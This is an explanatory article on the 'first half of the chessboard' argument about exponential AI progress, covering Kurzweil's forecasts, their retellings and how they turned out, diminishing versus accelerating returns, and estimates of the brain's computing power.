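# The "First Half of the Chessboard" Argument about AI Progress

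## The chessboard story and the argument built on it

The "first half of the chessboard" argument concerns how to interpret early, unimpressive results in artificial intelligence (AI). Its supporters hold that anything that grows by repeated doubling looks negligible for most of its history, so a field that seems barely to have started may be halfway to human-level AI, which could do roughly everything a person can do. The name comes from an old fable about the inventor of chess, which the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil applied to computers in the 1990s. People who build AI still reason this way. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said at Davos that an exponential seems to go very slowly, speeds up a little and then "just zooms past you", as Fortune (2026) reported.

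### The grains

In the fable, a ruler likes the new game of chess so much that he offers its inventor any reward. The inventor asks for one grain of wheat on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on up to the sixty-fourth. The ruler agrees at once because the request sounds small. Depending on the version, the ruler goes bankrupt or the inventor is executed. The earliest known written version dates from 1256.

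Square n holds 2^(n−1) grains. If S is the total on the first n squares, then S = 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) and 2S = 2 + 4 + … + 2^n. Subtracting S from 2S cancels every term except the 2^n in 2S and the 1 in S, so S = 2^n − 1. The next square holds 2^n grains, so each square holds exactly one grain more than all the earlier squares together.

The first 32 squares hold 2^32 − 1 grains, or 4,294,967,295. They weigh about 279 tonnes, which a king could supply. The whole board holds 2^64 − 1 grains, about 1.2 trillion tonnes, or more than 1,400 times what the world now harvests in a year. The second half holds 2^64 − 2^32 grains, which equals 2^32 × (2^32 − 1), or exactly 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) times as many as the first half.

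The same thing happens outside fables. World oil consumption doubled in a little under ten years during the 1950s and 1960s. As a result, President Jimmy Carter said in a 1977 speech, the world consumed more oil in each of those decades than in all the years before it.

### Doublings and amounts

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time. At a growth rate of r per year, its doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + r) years, which is about 18 months at 60% and about 70 years at 1%. Exponential growth can therefore be slow. Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, made this point in a 2018 blog post with the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, where the balance grows exponentially but the owner never gets suddenly rich.

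| Square | Grains on it | Doublings so far | Share of the last square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | one part in 9.2 quintillion |
| 16 | 32,768 | 15 | one part in 281 trillion |
| 32 | 2.1 billion | 31 | one part in 4.3 billion |
| 48 | 141 trillion | 47 | one part in 65,536 |
| 57 | 72 quadrillion | 56 | one part in 128 |
| 63 | 4.6 quintillion | 62 | one half |
| 64 | 9.2 quintillion | 63 | all of it |

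On an ordinary graph of the grains on each square, the curve looks flat until the high fifties. A logarithmic scale, on which equal steps represent equal multiplications, shows the number of doublings instead, so the curve becomes a straight line.

The table also shows two different midpoints. Half the doublings have happened by around square 32, when the amount is still a minute fraction of the target. The amount reaches half the target only at square 63, with one doubling left. Mixing up the two midpoints leads to very bad forecasts. For example, a dollar that earns 10% a year takes about 217 years to become a billion dollars and only 24 more to become ten billion. If the target is ten billion, an heir who sees in year 217 that the fund has reached a tenth of it, and multiplies the elapsed time by ten, will predict a total of about 2,170 years. But the fund has already gone through 90%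 of the multiplications it needs.

Kurzweil (2001) gave an example from the growth of the internet in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. In the 1980s, the internet doubled twice in two years, from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes (connected machines), without the general public noticing. A decade later, it again doubled twice in two years, from 20 million to 80 million nodes, and this time the public noticed.

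### The argument about AI

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some input to AI, usually computing power, doubles at regular intervals.
2. The doubling will continue.
3. Human-level ability lies a finite number of doublings away.
4. Ability follows the input.

Therefore, modest results so far are no evidence that the goal is distant.

All four premises appear in *Turing's Prophecy* (Kurzweil, 2001), the text of a 1995 speech. Kurzweil told his audience that computers double in speed and memory for the same cost every 18 months, and that enough new technologies were on the way to keep this going "for a very long time". He took the brain's raw processing capacity as the target. For the last premise, he expected a separate scientific project to help turn computing power into intelligence. Once hardware matched the brain, researchers would scan a brain and copy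 its design.

The third premise is weaker than it seems, because any target that is a finite multiple of the present level is a finite number of doublings away. A millionfold gap is about 20 doublings, and a trillionfold gap is about 40. The premise as it stands is uninformative because it doesn't specify how many doublings remain.

People draw two conclusions of very different strength from this argument. The weak one is that slow-looking progress doesn't show that the goal is far off. Suppose that ability grows in proportion to the input, and that onlookers notice nothing below 1% of the target. On the chessboard they see nothing for 57 squares, and all the visible progress comes in the last seven. The board looks as empty to them at square 50 as at square 20, so they can't tell which of the two they are on. This is a sound reply to anyone who infers from poor results so far that the goal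 is distant, but an empty-looking board doesn't show that the goal is near either.

The strong conclusion is that AI is already halfway, so the rest will come quickly. Reaching it requires knowing how many doublings have happened and how many remain. Both numbers are known in the fable because a chessboard has 64 squares, but for AI someone has to estimate the total number of doublings.

If the doubling time stays constant, the second half of the board takes exactly as long as the first, so the two counts alone do not show that change will come "quickly." An industry that needed fifty years for its first 32 doublings needs fifty more for the next 32, although nearly all of the total amount arrives late. The second half takes fewer years only if the doubling time itself shrinks, as Kurzweil argued it had. By his estimate, computer speed per unit cost doubled every three years between 1910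 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001.

Amodei combined the two conclusions in his remark at Davos. He said that an exponential looks slow before it looks fast, which is true of every exponential. He then added, according to Fortune, "I think we're on the precipice", which is a claim about where AI now is on the curve. He would need evidence other than the curve's shape to support that claim.

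### Diminishing returns, accelerating returns

The remaining premise, that ability follows the input, leaves the relationship between the two vague. Critics often object that AI shows diminishing returns, and supporters answer that technology shows accelerating returns. Both can be true of the same machine in the same year, because the two sides usually measure returns relative to different quantities.

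Returns diminish when each additional equal unit of input, such as a dollar or an arithmetic operation, adds less output than the one before. Returns accelerate when output grows by more in each successive period of time. Kurzweil used "returns" in this second sense to mean the speed, cost-effectiveness or overall power of a technology, and he argued that they grow exponentially over time because each generation of tools helps to build the next. Both terms are meaningless unless the speaker names the input and the output.

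Suppose a program's test score rises by 10 points each time its computing power doubles, and its computing power doubles every year. The score then rises by 10 points a year while computing power grows exponentially.

| Year | Computing power (units) | Score | Points gained per unit added that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 50 | 0.63 |
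| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | 0.02 |

The returns to computing power diminish sharply. In the tenth year, each unit raises the score by about a five-hundredth as much as it did in the first. But the score still rises by 10 every year, so progress over time neither slows nor accelerates.

Computer chess has behaved much like this. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares the computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with their Elo ratings, a scale on which a player 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. The programs' computing power grew by 38% a year, which implies a gain of about 34 points a year, close to the actual gain of 37.6.

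The paper attributes 88% of the variation in playing strength to computing power. This probably overstates the contribution of hardware, because software was improving over the same decades and a simple comparison can't easily separate the two. The paper also mentions a finding that a modern chess program would have played at world-champion level on a 1994 desktop computer.

The toy example poses a problem for the chessboard argument. If ability rises by a fixed step per doubling, progress is visible throughout. After half the doublings, the score is half the target, and a straight-line forecast from past scores is correct. A low score is then evidence that the goal is far off, at least in doublings. So the weak conclusion depends on ability staying low until late, as the number of grains does, or on people judging results by something other than the score. Chess gives some support for the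 second possibility. Ratings climbed steadily from 1957, but the chess master David Levy saw no point in a formal match against any program until 1977, because none was good enough to be worth playing. Someone who watched only for a win against a strong human would have seen no sign of progress in those twenty years.

Optimists and sceptics about AI often start from this same logarithmic relation. Sam Altman (2025), the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each doubling of resources adds about the same amount of intelligence. He offered this as a reason to expect continued rapid progress. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubted that progress would accelerate out of control, partly because keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. The two describe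 nearly the same relation between resources and progress, but they disagree about how the supply of resources will change and how much AI can do to improve itself.

A fixed step per doubling is only one possible relation. Output may also multiply by a fixed factor each time the input doubles, but by a factor smaller than two. Thompson and colleagues show that an exponentially growing input can then more than make up for its own diminishing returns, so that output grows exponentially too, with a longer doubling time. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) measured something of this kind in AI research as a whole. Patents and publications doubled about every ten years while computing resources doubled about every two. Over a decade, then, 32 times the computing went with twice the papers. Per unit of computing the returns diminish steeply, and over time they accelerate, because each decade adds more papers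 than the last. (Douglas and Verstyuk argue that the number of researchers matters too, so the ratio doesn't isolate what computing did.)

The choice of output can reverse the verdict just as easily. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, considered a language model that carries out a long task step by step. If it gets each step right with probability p, and one slip ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability p^t. The number of steps at which its chance of success falls to s is then

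H = ln(s) / ln(p).

If s is one half, a model that gets 98% of steps right can finish a task of about 34 steps. At 99% it can finish 69, at 99.5% it can finish 138, and at 99.75% it can finish 277. Each improvement in accuracy is half the size of the one before, yet each roughly doubles the length of task the model can finish. The same models therefore show diminishing returns on a plot of accuracy and exponential growth on a plot of task length.

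The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant during a task and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested how far real models depart from this by giving them a list of words, each with a number attached, and asking them to keep a running total as the words came in one at a time. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, and larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, roughly as the formula predicts. But accuracy also fell as the task went on, and even the best model in that experiment was below 50% within 15 turns. This was partly because models that had already made mistakes were more likely to make new ones. Larger models still showed this effect, but models that reasoned at length before answering did not.

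## Kurzweil's version, its retellings and its forecasts

Kurzweil attached dates to nearly every step of the argument, and many of those dates have passed. For much of his 1995 speech, *Turing's Prophecy*, he described the coming decades as if looking back from 2030, so the speech contains dozens of forecasts, some of them jokes.

### The board of 1995

Kurzweil laid the history of computing out on the chessboard, starting with the machines of the Second World War.

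| Square | Date | What Kurzweil placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | early 1940s | The first programmable computers |
| 6 to 11 | 1950s | Programs that prove theorems |
| 25 | early 1980s | A wave of new AI companies |
| 32 | 1995 | The end of the first half |
| 38 | about 2000 | Phone companies start to sell translated calls |
| 44 | 2010 | Most people use displays built into eyeglasses |
| 50 | 2020 | A personal computer matches the brain's raw capacity |
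| 64 | 2040 | A personal computer has 100 million times that capacity |

He also had to explain why AI had disappointed people on the way to square 32. In 1956 a program called Logic Theorist proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, half of them in under a minute each. Two of its creators, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Simon later said that by 1985 machines would do any work a man can do. Kurzweil explained these failures by saying that the problems people find hard had turned out to be easy for computers. Computers on squares 6 to 18 could prove theorems and play respectable chess, but they couldn't tell a dog from a cat, as any five-year-old can. On this account, computers gain different skills on different squares, and nobody knows in advance which ones will come late.

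Kurzweil also thought that people overlooked the AI they already had. By the early 1990s, programs were diagnosing electrocardiograms and making most of the buy-and-sell decisions in financial markets, while journalists asked what had happened to artificial intelligence. He compared them to visitors to a rain forest who ask where all the species are when there are a hundred species of ant within 50 feet.

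The squares are approximate. By Kurzweil's figures, the British codebreaking machine Colossus, built in 1943, was 1,500 times faster than its predecessor of 1940. That is more than ten doublings, enough to reach square 11 during the war, yet he assigned square 11 to the end of the 1950s. He also forecast a 100-million-fold increase between square 50 and square 64, although the fourteen doublings between them give a factor of only about 16,000. He got the larger number by assuming that chips would double in both density and speed every 18 months, so that brain-like computing would quadruple in that time. Twenty years contain 13.3 such periods, and 4^13.3 is about 100 million. Each square on Kurzweil's board therefore represents about a year and a half, and how much computing grows in that time depends on the kind of computing he had in mind.

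### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, repeated the chessboard passage almost word for word. The 2001 essay added a theory of why the doublings happen, and why they should come faster. Kurzweil stated his law of accelerating returns for any "evolutionary process", a term that for him covers both biological evolution and technology. Its main claims are these:

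1. Each stage of the process uses the more capable methods that the previous stage produced, so the rate of progress rises exponentially.
2. The returns of the process therefore rise exponentially too.
3. As the process becomes more effective, people devote more resources to it, so "the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially".
4. A particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually exhausts its potential, and a new method then takes over.

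The fourth claim is his reply to the objection that exponential growth always levels off. The first three he turned into a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that new knowledge accumulates in proportion to V:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW.

Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time. To get acceleration, Kurzweil added total spending on computers, N, which grows exponentially at a rate g from a starting level N₀. New knowledge now depends on all the computing in use, N × V:

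dW/dt = abN₀e^(gt) × W, so W = W₀ exp[(abN₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)].

The growth rate of W is now abN₀e^(gt), which itself grows exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. (Kurzweil's printed solution is slightly wrong. It simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², which accelerates more slowly than his own equations imply.)

The most important assumption is that a unit of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already know. If discoveries get harder to make, the acceleration is weaker and may disappear.

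For evidence, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, and found that the doubling time had shrunk from three years to one. He also claimed, much more broadly, that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The arithmetic is roughly right, since a rate that doubles every ten years yields nearly 15,000 such years in a century, and he expected the doubling to speed up. But people can't measure a "year of progress" as they can speed per $1,000.

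Kurzweil estimated the human brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. Extending his computing curve, he projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023 and one cent would buy it around 2037. Around 2049, $1,000 would buy the capacity of ten billion brains.

### Brynjolfsson, McAfee and Yglesias

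In 2011 the MIT researchers Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee used the chessboard to explain why computers had begun to do jobs that experts had thought safe from automation. WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* (2012) includes the relevant chapter of their book, *Race Against the Machine*. Their main example was driving. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had named driving in traffic as a task computers could not take over, and in that year's driverless race across the Mojave Desert the best vehicle covered less than eight miles of a 150-mile course. By October 2010, Google's cars had driven more than 140,000 miles with only minor help from the person behind the wheel.

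Brynjolfsson and McAfee estimated which square business computing had reached by counting from 1958, when the US Bureau of Economic Analysis added information technology as a category of business investment. They assumed a doubling every 18 months, so the first 32 doublings took 48 years and the second half began in 2006, eleven years later than on Kurzweil's board. They admitted that nobody could identify the square precisely.

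In *Race Against The Machine*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee linked the doublings to employment. They argued, in their own summary (2012), that each further doubling would increase the number of applications in which computers affect work. They were cautious about what computers could do at the time, calling them "lousy general problem solvers". They also pointed out that software had improved along with hardware. The computer scientist Martin Grötschel had found that computers solved a standard optimisation problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of 1,000, or about ten doublings, and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000, or more than fifteen, so counting only hardware doublings would miss most of the improvement.

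They wrote too early that the challenge of automating driving "has largely been met". Google's sister company Waymo didn't open fully driverless rides to the general public until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

The blogger Matthew Yglesias drew a simpler lesson from the book. In *The Back Half Of The Chessboard* (ThinkProgress, November 2011), he wrote that the changes of the next twenty years should dwarf those between 1991 and 2011. For computing power, this follows from steady doubling alone. Doubling every 18 months multiplies computing power by about 10,000 in twenty years, so each twenty-year period adds about 10,000 times as much as the one before. This is true from any square, so it doesn't depend on being in the back half of the board. If Yglesias meant changes in how people live, he also needed a reason to think they grow in proportion to computing power.

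### Drum and Lake Michigan

Kevin Drum, a writer at the magazine Mother Jones, read the same book that month and predicted that AI would jump from 10% of a human brain to 100% and that "it's going to seem like it came from nowhere". Frase (2011) quoted the line in *The Perils of Extrapolation* and objected that such growth usually levels off.

Going from 10% to 100% of a brain's computing power takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings, which is five years at 18 months each. Going from 1% to 10% also takes five years. Drum's last step feels sudden only if a tenth of a brain's computing power produces very little that anyone would call intelligence. That may be true of a machine that gains all its abilities together, but computers mastered chess, dictation and translation years apart, which gave people several smaller surprises.

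Drum's best-known illustration appeared in a long 2013 article about robots and jobs. *Kevin Drum’s Article about AI and Technology* quotes the passage. Drum asked readers to imagine having to fill an empty Lake Michigan, starting in 1940. They add one fluid ounce of water, then two ounces 18 months later, and keep doubling the amount every 18 months. By 1950 they have added about a gallon, and by 1970 about 16,000 gallons, enough for a suburban swimming pool. In 2000 there is perhaps a slight sheen on the lake bed, and in 2010 a few inches of water here and there. By 2020 the water is about 40 feet deep, and by 2025 the lake is full.

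The arithmetic is correct. Lake Michigan holds roughly 1.7 × 10^17 fluid ounces. Reaching that volume from a single ounce takes about 57 doublings, or about 86 years at 18 months each. ConservativeHome explained that Drum chose this lake because its volume in fluid ounces matches the brain's processing power in calculations per second. The lake improves on the chessboard in one respect, because its size represents an estimate of the target, which a critic can dispute.

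Drum used the lake to answer a common complaint from readers. Whenever he wrote about AI, they asked for examples, and he could offer only Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, or a driverless car. In Mother Jones' *Who Will Own Our Future Robot Overlords?*, he conceded that these seemed like "pretty weak tea", but argued that weak examples are exactly what one should expect on the way to AI. In a passage that The Daily Beast's *The Robots Are Coming!* (2013) quoted, he wrote that computers had gone from a trillionth of the human brain's power to a thousandth, which was still not much more than a hamster's.

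Drum said these examples showed "how close we are", but weak examples, like a board that still looks empty, are as consistent with a distant goal as with a near one. Only the estimate of a thousandth of a brain supported his optimism, and that estimate was unreliable. In *Our Coming Robot Revolution* (Mother Jones, February 2011), he had written that human-level AI needed hardware about a million times more powerful than existing machines, which he compared to an earthworm. By 2013 he put the gap at a thousandfold. If computing power doubled every 18 months, the gap would have narrowed by a factor of only about three in that time, so most of the change came from a different estimate of the brain or a different choice of computer to compare it with.

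Drum expected finished AI to come years after the lake was full. In his 2013 article, he predicted that computers would be as smart as people by 2040, fifteen years after the hardware was ready. He repeated the distinction in *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon* (Mother Jones, 2018), where he guessed that AI researchers would be able to afford brain-level computers in about a decade and that "true AI" would take two or three decades. He thought software was almost certainly the bottleneck.

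### How the hardware forecasts turned out

Kurzweil's curve predicted the growth of computing power well for about fifteen years. According to the formula in his essay, the computing that $1,000 buys should have grown about 12,900-fold between 2000 and 2015. A price list in Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers* allows a rough comparison. A billion arithmetic operations per second cost $1,300 in 2000 and eight cents in 2015, a 16,000-fold improvement. In both years, $1,000 bought 30% to 40% of the computing that the curve predicted, but the amount grew slightly faster than the curve.

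Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was also close. He expected them to match the brain's 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by 2010, and IBM's Sequoia had a theoretical peak of about that speed in 2012.

The forecast about personal computers failed. Kurzweil gave the date as 2020 in the speech and as both 2020 and 2023 in the essay. At the 2015 price, $1,000 bought about 12.5 trillion operations per second, 1/1,600 of his estimate for the brain. To close that gap by 2020, computing power per dollar would have had to double every five or six months. Instead, its growth slowed. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, performs about 105 trillion operations per second at standard precision. That is about 52 trillion per $1,000, roughly four times the 2015 figure and 1/380 of Kurzweil's estimate for the brain.

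Kurzweil's forecast looks better in a fairer comparison. He assumed that brain-like calculations would be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones, and neural networks can indeed work with much less precise arithmetic. With four-bit numbers, the same card performs nearly 1,700 trillion operations per second, so $1,000 buys about 1/24 of the computing he forecast. Drum's 2018 standard was looser, because he required only a machine that almost any AI researcher could afford. He estimated the brain's capacity at 30 thousand trillion operations per second. Eighteen of these cards would supply that in four-bit arithmetic for about $36,000 at the launch price, not counting the machines to hold them. Drum's forecast for the late 2020s was therefore reasonable for a well-funded laboratory.

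Kurzweil was much less successful at predicting how engineers would achieve the growth. In 1995 he expected superconducting circuits that give off no heat to arrive within five years. Chipmakers would then stack circuits into cubes, reaching a thousand layers over three decades, which would provide ten doublings. Shrinking the lines on a chip to 40 nanometres would provide another eight. Superconducting chips never reached the market, and heat is still one of the main limits on computing. Manufacturers stack memory cells hundreds of layers high, but processors remain mostly flat. Manufacturers reached 40-nanometre lines by about 2012, more than a decade earlier than he predicted, and kept shrinking them. The growth continued for longer than his critics might have expected, and most of it came from shrinking the lines, which he thought would contribute less than stacking.

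### How the forecasts of ability turned out

Most of these forecasts come from the 1995 speech. The one about chess dates from 1990, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts.

| Forecast | Kurzweil's date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the best human at chess | by 2000 | 1997 |
| Personal computers take dictation in continuous speech | 1997 | 1997, with Dragon NaturallySpeaking |
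| Paraplegics walk in robotic exoskeletons | about 1998 | US regulators cleared the first one for home use in 2014, and few people own one |
| Phone companies sell translated calls | early 2000s | NTT Docomo began doing so in Japan in 2012 |
| A program passes a Turing test, but experts reject the result | 2011 | 2014 |
| A program passes a Turing test, and experts are more receptive | 2021 | 2025 |
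| Machines reach human-level intelligence | by 2030 | Still open |

The two successful forecasts at the top were short-range, and Kurzweil made the one about dictation while running a company that sold speech recognition. The exoskeletons and the translated calls came a decade or more late.

The most interesting case is the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by exchanging written messages. Kurzweil imagined researchers in Texas announcing in 2011 that a program called TIM had passed, and AI experts rejecting the claim because the judge knew little about AI and the conversations were too short. Something very similar happened in London in 2014, when the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed after it fooled a third of the judges in five-minute chats. AI researchers dismissed the result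 for much the same reasons.

Kurzweil expected a better version of TIM in 2021. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then pick the human. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character, 73% of the time. That is a much stronger result than Goostman's, although five minutes is still short. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029, and the bet's rules require two-hour interviews.

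His forecast for the Turing test was therefore off by about four years, but he expected a different method to succeed. In the speech, he predicted that a project to scan the whole human brain would finish in 2029 and supply the design for human-level AI. Neuroscientists are nowhere near that. In 2024 they published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. OpenAI instead made GPT-4.5 by training a neural network mainly on text. Kurzweil had also mentioned this possibility in the 2001 essay, where he wrote that people could train neural networks to understand language, that computers would read on their own by the 2010s, and that they could then read all of the world's literature. He considered copying the brain the more compelling plan.

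### Adoption, and the date of 2029

Kurzweil's least accurate predictions were about how people would use technology. He predicted that most reading would move to screens by 2000 and that paper use would fall by half in the late 1990s. He also expected most computer users to have displays in their eyeglasses by 2010 and Walmart to close its last physical store in 2018. Walmart still has more than 10,000 stores. The Walmart prediction may have been a joke, but all of these predictions overestimated the speed of change. How quickly people adopt something depends on its price, their habits and what they already own, none of which doubles every 18 months. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that forecasters overestimate the short term because they leave out necessary details, and his own forecasts for the late 1990s fit that description well.

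These differences help explain why people disagree so much about Kurzweil's record. In 2010 he put his own accuracy at 86%, but according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, some independent estimates were much lower. Someone who counts a forecast as correct if there was a working prototype will score him far higher than someone who asks whether ordinary people had the product by the stated year.

Kurzweil's most important forecast has hardly changed. In 1995 he expected human-level machines by 2030, and in 1999 he settled on 2029. In Worth's *The Evolution Revolution*, he says that a Stanford conference then polled AI experts about this claim, and that the consensus was that it would take hundreds of years, while a quarter of the experts thought it would never happen. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) keeps the dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the "singularity", when he expects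 people to have merged with far more powerful machines.

With three years left, Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 looks much more plausible than the experts' answer of centuries. But even if the date proves right, some of his original reasoning was wrong. He assumed that a personal computer would match the brain by 2020, which didn't happen, and that a finished brain scan would provide the software, which won't happen in time. AI companies instead bought enormous amounts of expensive hardware and trained their models on text.

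## How the halfway point is chosen

Kurzweil put the middle of the board in 1995, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee put it in 2006. All three counted doublings of computing power at roughly 18 months each. The dates differ because Kurzweil started counting in the early 1940s and the other two started in 1958. No measurement could settle which date is right, because the midpoint of an exponential curve depends on where someone chooses to start and end it.

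### A curve that looks the same everywhere

Suppose a quantity y doubles every T years, so that y(t) = y₀ × 2^(t/T). After another s years it is

y(t + s) = y₀ × 2^((t+s)/T) = 2^(s/T) × y(t).

The multiplier 2^(s/T) depends on how long one waits, not on when one starts, so every stretch of the curve is a scaled copy of every other stretch of the same length. Without numbers on the vertical axis, a reader couldn't tell the first ten doublings from the last ten.

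The bend people see in an exponential curve comes from how they draw the graph. On a linear graph whose top edge is the latest value, the curve stays in the lowest hundredth of the picture until about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100) before the right-hand edge. With an 18-month doubling time, that is about ten years. The curve therefore seems to start rising around 1970 on a graph that ends in 1980, and around 2000 on a graph of the same trend that ends in 2010. Viewers in both years would think the turning point had just passed.

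Kurzweil (2007) accepted that an exponential has no mathematical "knee", a word he often used for the bend in the curve. He defended the word on practical grounds, arguing that doubling a thousand nodes on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, affects far fewer people than doubling 100 million nodes on the internet. That is true, but it means the knee depends on how many people there are to affect, which can't be read from the curve.

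To say how far along a process is, one needs a starting amount x₀, a present amount x and a target. The share of the doublings already done is then

share = log(x / x₀) / log(target / x₀).

Half the doublings are complete when x = √(x₀ × target), where x₀ is the starting value and x is the current value. Converting this value to a date also requires the doubling time. If the doubling time has changed, half the doublings will not have taken half the years.

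Some choices of unit don't affect where the halfway point falls. Switching from operations to billions of operations divides all three amounts by the same number, so their ratios stay the same. Counting quadruplings instead of doublings halves both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so its value doesn't change. It changes the number of squares, however, which matters if the board must have 64. Kurzweil fitted a 100-million-fold gain, or nearly 27 doublings, into the last fourteen squares of his chessboard.

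### The first square

The economist William Nordhaus started his count much earlier than the others, from arithmetic done by hand. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares 253 calculators and computers with a person working by hand. On its scale, a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 has one unit of computing power. Computers had improved on that by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the standard. That is 41 to 46 doublings, well into the second half of a 64-square board. If each doubling took 18 months, counting back from 2007 puts the 32nd between 1986 and 1994.

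The 18-month doubling time is used for convenience, because the series has no single doubling time. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk with one of its adding machines worked six times as fast as a clerk without one, which is fewer than three doublings. Nordhaus found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, so an average over the whole period describes neither the adding machines nor the computers. He also had to change his measure of performance, from addition speed for the early machines to a formula that included other attributes, and finally to the computer industry's standard test programs.

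Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, moves across the board much faster. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012, took about 5 × 10^17 operations to train. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 in 2022, which is 22 doublings in ten years. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counted from 2010 and put the growth by 2022 at ten-billion-fold, or 33 doublings. Models in 2010 were so small that starting two years earlier adds about eleven squares. By 2022, a board started in 2010 had just entered its second half, while one started with AlexNet was still ten squares away from it.

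The halfway point also depends on whose computer one counts. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that the machines AI researchers actually used stayed at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) from roughly 1960 to 1990. *Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025) gives Moravec's explanation, which is that computers got cheaper, but the number of researchers grew and funders kept each researcher's machine small. A board based on the typical AI researcher's computer would have stayed on the same square for those thirty years, while Kurzweil's board, which tracked what money could buy, advanced by nearly twenty squares.

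### The last square

The number 64 comes from chess and has nothing to do with AI. Kurzweil puts the point where a personal computer matches a human brain at square 50. If that is the target, halfway is around square 25, in the early 1980s. By 1995, when he said the first half was ending, computers had already gone through 63% of the doublings needed to reach it.

The curve doesn't determine the target, which for most of the argument's history has come from estimates of the brain's computing power. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) began with the retina because engineers had written programs that do some of the same work. He estimated that matching its detection of edges and motion would take 1,000 MIPS. The brain is 100,000 times larger, so he put it at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. His earlier estimate had been a tenth of that. As he recalled in *Robot Predictions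 Evolution*, he had instead scaled up the same retina figure by the number of neurons, which gave 10 trillion operations per second. He expected a $10,000 computer to reach that by about 2020 or 2030.

Kurzweil's estimate of 2 × 10^16 is 200 times Moravec's later one. Much of the difference comes from Kurzweil's assumption that each connection in the brain performs 200 calculations per second. Connections between neurons carry a signal only about 0.1 to 2 times per second, and replacing 200 with 2 reduces his estimate a hundredfold, to 2 × 10^14. But his estimate isn't necessarily too high, because a computer might need many operations to imitate one signal.

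Drum's lake, which starts with one fluid ounce in 1940 and doubles every 18 months, shows what a hundredfold change does to the dates.

| | Full-size lake | Lake a hundredth the size |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings to fill it | 57.2 | 50.6 |
| Halfway in doublings | 1983 | 1978 |
| Full | 2026 | 2016 |

A hundredfold change in the target moves the arrival date by 6.6 doublings, which is ten years here. It moves the halfway date by only five years, so a claim about the halfway point is safer than one about arrival, but less useful.

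The most thorough estimate of the brain's computing power is in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. One adds up the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms. Another scales up from a part, such as the retina, that software can already partly imitate. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit, and the last is based on how much information moves around the brain. Carlsmith found figures from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, and put the chance that they require more than 10^21 at less than 10%.

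The plausible range alone covers 13 doublings, or about twenty years if each takes 18 months. Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates both fall within it. All of these figures are estimates of how much computing power would be enough, and a better design than the brain's might need less.

The answer also depends on which resource one thinks limits the brain. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, from the AI forecasting project AI Impacts, measures communication instead of arithmetic. Its measure is how many connections a machine can follow per second as it works through a large network. By this count, the paper estimates that the brain is between one and thirty times as fast as IBM's Sequoia supercomputer. Sequoia had already matched Kurzweil's estimate of the brain in arithmetic, so it had either reached the last square or was up to five squares short of it, depending on the measure.

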